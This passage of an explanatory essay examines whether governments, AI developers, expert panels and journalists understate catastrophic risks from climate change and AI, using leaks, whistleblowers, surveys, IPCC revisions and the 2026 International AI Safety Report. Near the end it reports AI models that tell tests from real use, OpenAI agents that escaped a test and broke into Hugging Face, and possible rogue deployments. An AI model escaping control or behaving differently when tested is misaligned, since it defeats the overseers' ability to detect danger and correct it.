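Governments have also published many alarming assessments. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced computer systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, warned that month of significant harm if AI became able to escape human control, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances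 pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

Most of these warnings suit the agencies that issued them. The NCSC called for urgent investment in cyber security alongside its November warning, and governments find it easier to discuss attackers than their own failures. The British ecosystem assessment, by contrast, raised awkward questions about diets, food prices and aid. Even so, Burnham's government convened a taskforce on climate and nature in October 2026 to identify the most serious security risks, and appointed Richard Nugee, a retired general who had praised the assessment in Parliament. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *World-first taskforce to protect communities from climate change*, the taskforce's members will make independent recommendations.

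Self-interest does not easily explain why the Trump administration published the American climate assessment of November 2018, which warned that climate change could cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century. President Trump told reporters that he did not believe it. The administration released it on the Friday after Thanksgiving, when few people were reading the news. Congress requires these assessments, whereas no law required Britain to publish its ecosystem assessment. This legal difference may explain the different outcomes better than any difference in the two governments' honesty.

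### What leaks and information requests can show about frequency

These cases are weak evidence of how often officials withhold or soften grave findings, because each came to light through a different accident. Green Alliance could request the British assessment because people knew that its launch had been cancelled. If ministers had never planned to publish it, people might not have known there was anything to request.

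The Bush administration's edits to climate reports give a rough idea of how much ordinary scrutiny misses. Drafts leaked in 2005 showed dozens of changes, and two years later investigators with legal powers found 294 in one document. Scrutiny had increased after the 2006 election, much as it did for Arthur Andersen's former clients after the firm collapsed. But this comparison counts edits rather than suppressed reports, and it covers an office already under suspicion, so it can't be generalized to other departments.

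Researchers could do better with a method that biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They compare two separate catches and see how many fish appear in both:

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) ÷ number in both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaks had exposed 20 suppressed reports in one country, information requests had exposed 15, and 5 appeared on both lists. The estimated total would be 60, of which the public would know about 30. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but a leak often prompts a request, as news of the Downing Street block apparently did, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also miss any reports that neither leaks nor requests could expose. Surveys of government scientists can detect some pressure that never produced a leaked document.

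Leaks also sometimes lead to false claims of suppression. In February 2004 the Observer reported that American defence chiefs had suppressed a secret report on abrupt climate change. The document was an unclassified scenario by two outside consultants, and Fortune magazine had described it weeks earlier, so it should not be counted as a case of suppression.

Britain may already have a better basis for estimating how often governments withhold or soften information about risks. Officials there base the public National Risk Register, whose 2023 edition covers 89 risks, on a longer classified assessment. Members of Parliament with security clearance could compare the two and publish the number of risks that officials left out or described more mildly, without identifying them.

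## What employees and experts say in private, in public and in surveys

Employees hear things that nobody writes down, so their testimony can fill gaps that leaks and information requests leave. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and came close to alleging concealment in a post on the social network X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

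VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two Anthropic employees who had not resigned replied the same day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, agreed that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction.

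### What the Anthropic staff knew at first hand

The posts mix things the three men had heard or believed themselves with generalisations and predictions.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people sound calmer in the press than in private | Coxon | Conversations he took part in, but he named nobody and quoted no pair of statements |
| Anthropic staff call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" | Coxon | Colleagues' words, as he remembers them |
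| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent | Hubinger | Certain evidence of what he believes, and weak evidence of the true chance |
| Concern rises with seniority | Marks | His impression; he gave no figures |
| The people building AI think it could kill everyone by 2030 | Coxon | A generalisation from two companies |
| Competition will make companies cut corners | Coxon | A prediction |

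Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. People at Anthropic debated the risks openly, according to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his interview with TIME. He found executives' true views harder to discern at OpenAI, where he had spent most of his three years, because fear of leaks discouraged frank discussion.

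Coxon's colleagues confirmed less than the headlines suggested. Hubinger and Marks said the fear was real but did not mention executives softening their language. Hubinger's estimate also extends to about 2036 rather than the end of the decade. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". His comment might cover the claim about the press, but it is too general to count as independent confirmation.

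In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples. One executive's private and public statements about the same risk, made a week apart, would have been far better evidence than Coxon's summary.

### How far the private fear differed from public statements

Much of what Coxon described was already public. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 per cent. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* also quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who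 joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week. He said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level".

When a journalist called him a doomer, Coxon pointed to the same evidence, replying that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said in public. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he was not revealing any hidden beliefs. His testimony therefore better supports the view that executives soften their tone in public than the view that they hide their beliefs. They may do so for an honest reason, such as wanting officials to take them seriously. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues for discussing the risks in a "sober, fact-based" way.

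Hubinger's post differed more substantially from the company's statement to the press. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. That week an Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that the company built models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Both statements can be true, because a company can be ahead of its rivals and still unprepared. But someone who read only the spokesperson's comparison would be more reassured than someone who read Hubinger's post. The townspeople who read that their dam's risk of failure was "as low as 2 per cent" were reassured in a similar way. The spokesperson also mentioned "unprecedented risks", which makes the understatement milder.

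The company's risk reports don't contradict its staff. According to TheWrap (2026), Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models posed no risk of extinction. A report can therefore honestly rate today's models as low-risk and still leave out most of what frightens the people who wrote it.

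Coxon's resignation is evidence against the view that the warnings were marketing, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and so could not gain from a rise in their price, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. The statement "We do not yet have a plan" was also unlikely to attract investors to a company about to sell shares, and one result was that Senator Bernie Sanders promised to introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon did gain fame, and he has said he would like to work as an independent commentator, which gives him a motive to exaggerate. Hubinger and Marks, however, risked annoying their employer.

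Some warnings came from people who were not selling an employer's product. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He put the chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence at about 50 per cent, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*.

These volunteers can't show how common their view is, because people who thought the danger remote had little reason to resign over it or post about it. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Without the number who saw the letter and declined, we can't tell what share signed.

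### Silence that OpenAI paid for

Before May 2024, outsiders could easily have mistaken the silence of former OpenAI staff for a lack of criticism. Departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company stood to lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed also agreed not to mention that the agreement existed. In Pozen's terms this was a deep secret, because the public had no reason to ask why so few former employees complained.

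Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms that May, Sam Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and dropped the condition. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which they said appeared to make staff seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied trying to prevent such reports.

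In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks and have only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who go public after those channels fail.

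The letter alleged that companies knew more than they said, but it did not disclose what they knew. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was a little more specific when he resigned that May, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's priorities, which he had seen for himself, not a hidden estimate of danger.

### What protects staff who speak now

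California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting a danger that they have reasonable cause to believe in. Developers also may not use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. These employees may also report breaches of the law itself. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger.

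The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Coxon's post would probably have met none of the law's conditions, since he trained models, addressed the public and described a danger from systems that nobody had built yet. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 53 covers fewer kinds of workers than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024 and sets a higher threshold for what they can disclose.

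A higher bar filters out trivial complaints and protects trade secrets, but it also excludes early warnings. An engineer who knows that a safety test is badly designed may be unable to say whether the flaw could lead to 5 deaths or 5,000. Most older whistleblower laws protect people who report law-breaking. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that such laws might not easily cover someone reporting an extinction risk that breaks no rule.

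The EU's protections are broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects whistleblowers who go to the press if authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, but Transformer judged late that year that new federal protection was unlikely in the short term.

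Companies' whistleblowing policies matter too, because most insiders try internal channels first. By July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier company to have published its policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a non-profit that supports insiders. OpenAI published it after the row over its exit agreements. Late that year, Anthropic was preparing to become the second. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

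A published whistleblowing policy does not show whether it works. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and lists none that publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. In a 2024 study, 54 per cent of about 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. The non-profit also quotes anonymous AI staff, one of whom expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. It does not say how many people it surveyed, so the quotations show that some staff distrust the channels but not how many.

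### Surveys of government scientists

Surveys can reach people who would never resign in public. But scientists who have suffered interference are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and the groups that run these surveys usually take a side on the issue. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has surveyed American federal scientists since 2005, campaigns against political interference in science. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the scientists' trade union, hired the polling firm Environics to run the Canadian survey.

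The minimum share of invited people who had a problem to report is the number who reported one divided by the number invited. This treats everyone who ignored the questionnaire as having nothing to report, so it holds regardless of who chose to reply. It still assumes that the people who replied told the truth.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Main finding among those who replied | Minimum share of everyone invited |
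|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal climate scientists, published 2007 | More than 1,600 | 279 (about 17%) | 46% had perceived or experienced pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" | About 8% |
| Canadian federal scientists, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26%) | 90% did not feel free to speak to the media about their work | 24% |
| US federal scientists at 16 agencies, 2018 | More than 63,000 | 4,211 (about 7%) | 50% said political interests hindered science-based decisions | About 3% |
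| Australian ecologists, published 2021 | Open invitation | 220 | 34% of those in government reported undue interference by their employer | Unknown |

The 2018 American figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate of how common the problem was. The Canadian survey is much stronger evidence. Besides the 90 per cent, 24 per cent of respondents said that somebody had directly asked them to exclude or alter information in a federal document for non-scientific reasons. Those respondents number nearly 1,000, or at least 6 per cent of all the scientists invited, and they were reporting something that had happened to them rather than a feeling about their workplace.

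Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2007 American question combined scientists who had experienced pressure with those who had only perceived it, so one notorious edit could lead many scientists to report pressure. In this case documents support the scientists, because congressional investigators found that the White House had made hundreds of changes to a single climate plan in the same period.

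Comparisons between years or groups are more informative than single percentages, since the same biases probably affect both sides. When the Canadian union repeated its survey in 2017, after a new government had relaxed the rules on talking to journalists, the share who did not feel free to speak fell from 90 to 53 per cent. The Australian survey, led by the ecologist Don Driscoll, included university staff, of whom only 5 per cent reported undue interference, compared with 34 per cent in government and 30 per cent in industry. The Australian sample is small and self-selected, but self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold difference between government and university staff.

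None of these surveys asked about catastrophic risks. The closest is a Canadian question about a departmental decision that could harm public health, safety or the environment. About 86 per cent of respondents did not think they could share their concerns with the public or the media without censure or retaliation. This shows how many feared speaking out, but not how many had a danger to report.

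Evidence from American officials since 2025 consists mostly of open letters and the reaction to them. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a letter accusing its leaders of ignoring science. The next month staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, warned Congress that cuts and inexperienced leaders could lead to another disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Most signed anonymously, and the agency suspended some who gave their names. That year the government also cancelled its annual survey of federal employees, which had included a question on whether they could report suspected law-breaking without fear of reprisal. Researchers could still include that question in an unofficial survey, but employees who have watched colleagues lose their posts may doubt a promise of anonymity.

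### What experts expect when nobody quotes them by name

If scientists were softening their public message, their confidential forecasts should be worse than those in the reports they sign. In 2024 the Guardian tried to contact every lead author and review editor of IPCC reports since 2018. It reached 843, of whom 380 (45 per cent) replied. Of those 380, 77 per cent expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, and 42 per cent expected at least 3°C. In a separate academic survey of 211 IPCC authors that year, the median forecast was 2.7°C.

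The published figures were no lower. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report projected about 3.2°C of warming by 2100 if governments did not strengthen the policies in place at the end of 2020. The UN Environment Programme estimated later that year that countries' pledges would lead to 2.5 to 2.9°C. Forecasts of warming also depend on what governments and voters will do, and climate scientists are not experts on that.

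The gap was wider over the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Only 6 per cent of the Guardian's respondents thought the world would meet it, while governments were still promising to keep it "within reach". These positions are compatible, because the IPCC's published pathways showed that meeting the target was possible, and the survey measured what respondents thought was likely. Somebody who heard only the slogan would have been more hopeful than the scientists, although the IPCC's own projection could have corrected that impression.

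In confidential surveys, AI researchers express a good deal of concern, but less than Hubinger or Irving. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Nolan. The figure was 10 per cent when the question specified humans losing control of AI. One person could not consistently give both answers, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. But the researchers had put the questions to different groups, and naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

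AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, about 15 per cent of those it invited. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The organisers limited the clues about the subject in their invitations, so worried researchers had less reason than usual to volunteer. But by the method in the table above, the minimum share of invited researchers who would give that answer is still 6 to 8 per cent.

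Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how researchers ask for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the typical answer was 5 per cent when people wrote a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they had examples of very rare events for comparison. Experts may be less affected by how the question is asked. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a typical estimate of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and people with a record of accurate forecasts gave 0.38 per cent.

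A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 is evidence against Coxon's claim. Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, drawn from speakers and authors at AI conferences, and 5,410 members of the public. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Only 15 per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

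Pew's respondents had no need to impress a journalist, so their optimism was probably sincere. But Pew asked about AI's overall effect, and a person can expect AI to do mostly good and still fear a small chance of disaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Pew also surveyed its respondents between August and October 2024, before the escapes and the rapid progress that alarmed staff in 2026.

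These surveys do not support the idea that AI experts in general hide a bleaker view than the public has heard. Amodei's 25 per cent is well above the typical researcher's estimate, though he was describing a broader range of bad outcomes. Leaders of AI companies may exaggerate, or they may see unreleased models that conference authors do not. Marks's observation that concern rises with seniority fits the second explanation, but the pattern could also arise because Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, promoted people who agreed with them.

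An anonymous survey of everyone at the frontier AI companies could distinguish between these possibilities, but no such survey appears to be public. It would need to ask staff how large they think the risk is, and whether their employer's public statements make it sound larger, smaller or about the same. If an outside body surveyed all the companies at once and published the response rates, it would also be easier to spot a company that discouraged its staff from answering.

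## Whether expert reports and news coverage understate the risks

Most people learn about climate change and AI from journalists, not from surveys of researchers or companies' risk reports, and journalists often rely on panels of experts to sum up the evidence. If the panels or the journalists habitually understate the risks, the public will underestimate the danger even though nobody has hidden anything. Panels and journalists could also exaggerate the danger, because frightening forecasts attract more readers than moderate ones and, according to some critics of climate science, more research money.

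### What governments change in the IPCC's summary

Governments send written comments on a draft of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, and its authors revise it before governments meet to approve it line by line. Delegates can object at the meeting, but the scientists who chair it propose the new wording. Because every sentence needs the governments' consensus and must match the full report, one stubborn delegation can get an accurate sentence deleted or made vaguer, but would struggle to insert a false one. So any bias that governments introduce should consist mostly of omissions.

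For the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions, 42 governments and the EU sent 4,954 comments on a 43-page draft, or about 115 a page. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) found that oil-producing countries commented more than others. So did small island states, whose survival is at stake, so the pressure was not all towards a weaker text. The number of comments also shows how hard governments tried to influence the text, not whether they succeeded. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) found that IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country they worked in. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, because authors employed directly by governments showed no such favouritism. But in a survey experiment with 225 IPCC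 authors, the government's nationality made no difference, so the explanation is uncertain. Such favouritism helps countries with many scientists, whether they want a stronger text or a weaker one.

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with final versions of all eight summaries in the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. In the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, they counted 886 changes. IPCC authors made 598 of these before the approval meeting, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made in the meeting more often concerned policy relevance or added examples.

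These results are reassuring, but the researchers had helped to produce the summary whose changes they classified. Greater length is also a poor measure of frankness, since added qualifications can double the length of a sentence. The researchers' figures for politically sensitive passages are more informative.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words in final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature (2013) | 132 | 217 |
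| The apparent slowdown in warming after 1998 (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Global economic costs (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Box on dangerous climate change, impacts summary (2014) | 445 | 593 |
| Box on dangerous climate change, overall summary (2014) | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation on emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 |

Governments also could not agree on three figures and ten parts of figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, so these were removed. Most of the deep cuts therefore concerned who had caused the problem and what countries should do together, which affects who pays. The deleted box did concern danger, but governments had already approved a longer version of it in the impacts summary. The 2007 impacts summary gives more reason for suspicion. For every 100 words added to it, 47 were deleted, the highest ratio of the eight summaries. The meeting that approved it was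 unusually tense, and Mach and colleagues cannot tell whether the tension caused the cuts or whether delegates became irritated because the authors had already rewritten so much.

Later reporting fits the same pattern. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 summary. Its report relied on Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only news organisation allowed into the meeting. According to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, delegates lobbied, often successfully, to weaken or remove references to the environmental harm caused by fossil fuels and meat, and to add support for carbon capture. The summary gives a fairly full account of the danger but is vaguer about its causes and remedies.

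Governments can also affect when a report appears. Carbon Brief's *‘Frustrating and disappointing’ meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* (April 2026) reported that countries had again failed to agree on dates for the next assessment. Many want it in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. Others say this schedule would give researchers in poorer countries too little time to contribute. Both sides may be sincere, but a late report would leave the 2028 negotiators without the newer evidence.

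### Scientists' own caution

Scientists may soften their findings before any government sees them. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argue that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". Their profession values restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Years of being accused of alarmism may also make them more cautious. Oreskes also co-wrote the studies of Exxon's documents.

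The evidence for this argument is a comparison of IPCC projections with what happened next.

| Subject | What IPCC reports projected | Outcome by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | The 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year | It rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Models for the 2007 report showed a slower decline | Record lows in 2007 and 2012 |
| Global temperature | The 1990 report projected too much warming; the next three did better | Broadly in line with the later reports |
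| Strong hurricanes | The 2007 report expected them to become more intense | Ten experts reached a similar, slightly weaker conclusion in 2010 |
| Thawing permafrost | Projections left out the greenhouse gases it would release | Too early to compare |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | A range of scenarios | Near the top of the range until the financial crisis |

The table contains more underestimates of change than overestimates, but it covers few subjects and short periods, and several of the underlying studies used the same data. Some entries also look different now. Emissions came closer than any other entry to matching a worst case, but their growth later slowed. The record low for Arctic sea ice set in 2012 still stood in 2025. In 2025 the geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found that the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of about 8 cm of sea-level rise over 30 years was close to the actual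 9 cm. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so the total was accurate partly because other errors offset this one.

Ice sheets are the best-supported case of understatement. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, a range that left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea. Some scientists thought this far too cautious. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen reports that the glaciologist Richard Alley, an IPCC author, defended it by saying "we don't know enough to give an answer". New findings soon seemed to support the IPCC. It had also disclosed the omission in the summary itself, and it lacked the knowledge to give a fuller estimate, so it was not withholding one. But anyone who quoted 59 cm as the upper limit misled readers. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that it could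 not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, though it had low confidence in the processes involved.

The IPCC's language is also cautious. It attaches standard terms to its findings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted these terms in the 2013 volume on physical science and found that the average level of confidence was only "medium". That would be honest if the evidence was middling. A better test would be to check how many of the "likely" statements later proved true. If nearly all of them did, the IPCC was underconfident, but if 70 or 80 per cent did, "likely" was the right word.

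People who accuse scientists of deliberate exaggeration often quote the late climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". Brysse and colleagues quote the rest of the passage, in which Schneider described a conflict between getting attention and including every caveat, and hoped that scientists could be both effective and honest. His words show that climate scientists felt tempted to exaggerate, but the projections in the table show little sign that the IPCC exaggerated.

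### Which degrees of warming the reports discuss

A panel can describe every finding accurately and still leave a false impression by concentrating on the mildest futures. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared how often the IPCC's reports from 2013 to 2019 mentioned each temperature with how likely that temperature was. The comparison assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 700 parts per million, up from a little over 410 at the time.

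At that concentration, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10 per cent probability but accounted for less than 1 per cent. Over half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked for a special report on that target.

The result depends heavily on the assumed concentration. According to Jehn and colleagues, governments' stated policies would lead to about 550 parts per million. At that level, if the special report on 1.5°C is left out, the attention given to each level of warming roughly matches its probability. The probabilities come from a 2015 book and describe warming that would take centuries to arrive in full. The counts, however, overstate how much the reports discuss a much hotter world, because many of the higher figures refer to something else, such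 as local warming in the Arctic or the end of the last ice age.

The group later extended the search to every IPCC report since 1990 and found that the emphasis on lower temperatures began with the fifth assessment. In the sixth, only 14 per cent of the temperatures mentioned were above 2°C. Critics replied that the reports also discuss severe warming by naming scenarios instead of temperatures. A graph of the highest-emissions scenario shows a world more than 4°C hotter but may not print "4°C", and such graphs are common in the sixth assessment. Mentions of that scenario rose by about 10 per cent between the fifth and sixth assessments. Both counts can be right if the reports concentrate on governments' chosen targets and on an extreme scenario, and neglect the range from about 2 to 3.5°C, where most forecasts fall.

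In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes directly. They asked how warming might cause mass extinctions, how it might kill very large numbers of people, and how failures in food, finance and politics could set each other off. They also proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. In reply, the environmental researchers Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie wrote that scientists should neither understate nor overstate such risks, and that research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions. A study can explore an unlikely outcome without exaggerating if it states how unlikely the outcome is.

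### The scenario called "business as usual"

For years, climate scientists failed to meet that condition when they used RCP8.5, a scenario named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. Its designers took it from the top end of published scenarios that assumed no climate policies. Many researchers used it in studies of damage, partly because large climate changes are easier to distinguish from natural variation, and they described it as "business as usual".

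In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, who both accept mainstream climate science, wrote that it was misleading to call the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". The scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which was increasingly unlikely as clean energy became cheaper. They thought policies at the time would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in the scenario.

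The error affected public warnings. The American climate assessment of November 2018, which forecast losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, used this scenario for its headline figures and described it as growth in emissions "at historic rates". Its estimates of the three largest losses (from lost work, deaths in extreme temperatures and damage to coastal property) were 22 to 58 per cent lower under an intermediate scenario. Readers who took the higher figures as a forecast would have substantially overestimated the losses, though the report also gave the lower figures.

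In April 2026 the international team that designs scenarios for climate models called the emissions levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible". The team cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes a post in which President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied on 20 May that it had not written the team's paper and did not own the scenarios, and that SSP5-8.5 had been the most extreme of the five it used for illustration.

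The IPCC is right that it did not invent the scenario, but its authors chose to feature it. They wrote in the body of the 2021 report that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low, but few people who saw the graphs would have found that sentence.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against climate regulation, argues in *RCP8.5* that the scenario of that name misinformed numerous costly rules. It also reports that total carbon dioxide emissions in the new highest scenario are about 40 per cent lower than in SSP5-8.5. Even so, the *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the research programme that coordinates the models, states that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new scenario, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The designers also dropped the most optimistic case, so even the new lowest scenario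 no longer stays below 1.5°C. *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, concludes that both the upper and lower limits of the scenarios that the Netherlands uses for planning remain possible.

The dispute is about how much people will emit. Model forecasts of how temperature responds to emissions have been mostly accurate. In 2020 Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between projected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Exxon's scientists had a similar record. The evidence therefore shows that ice loss has been understated, many studies have overstated damage, and global temperature projections have had no consistent error in either direction.

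### How the main expert report on AI describes severe risks

The closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Over 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, so diplomats could not remove text. Like the IPCC, the experts recommend no specific policies, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes.

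The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is restrained but not reassuring. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the full risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, but are improving in relevant areas. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities. The report also states that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. A careful reader would learn that the tests are unreliable and that companies released products without being able to rule out their worst uses.

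Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. This does not disprove the February statement, because OpenAI regained control of the agents. But METR, using companies' private information, judged that AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, just after the report appeared. Bengio's team relied mainly on published evidence, so its assessment was bound to lag behind the evidence available to companies.

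An expert panel can understate a risk because it lacks access to information, even if no member is timid and no government interferes. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the AI experts point out that developers often keep control over key information and that tests before release do not always predict behaviour afterwards. The experts could declare this gap but had no power to fill it. The IPCC has less of this problem because it assesses about 50,000 scientific papers a year and oil companies cannot keep atmospheric temperatures secret.

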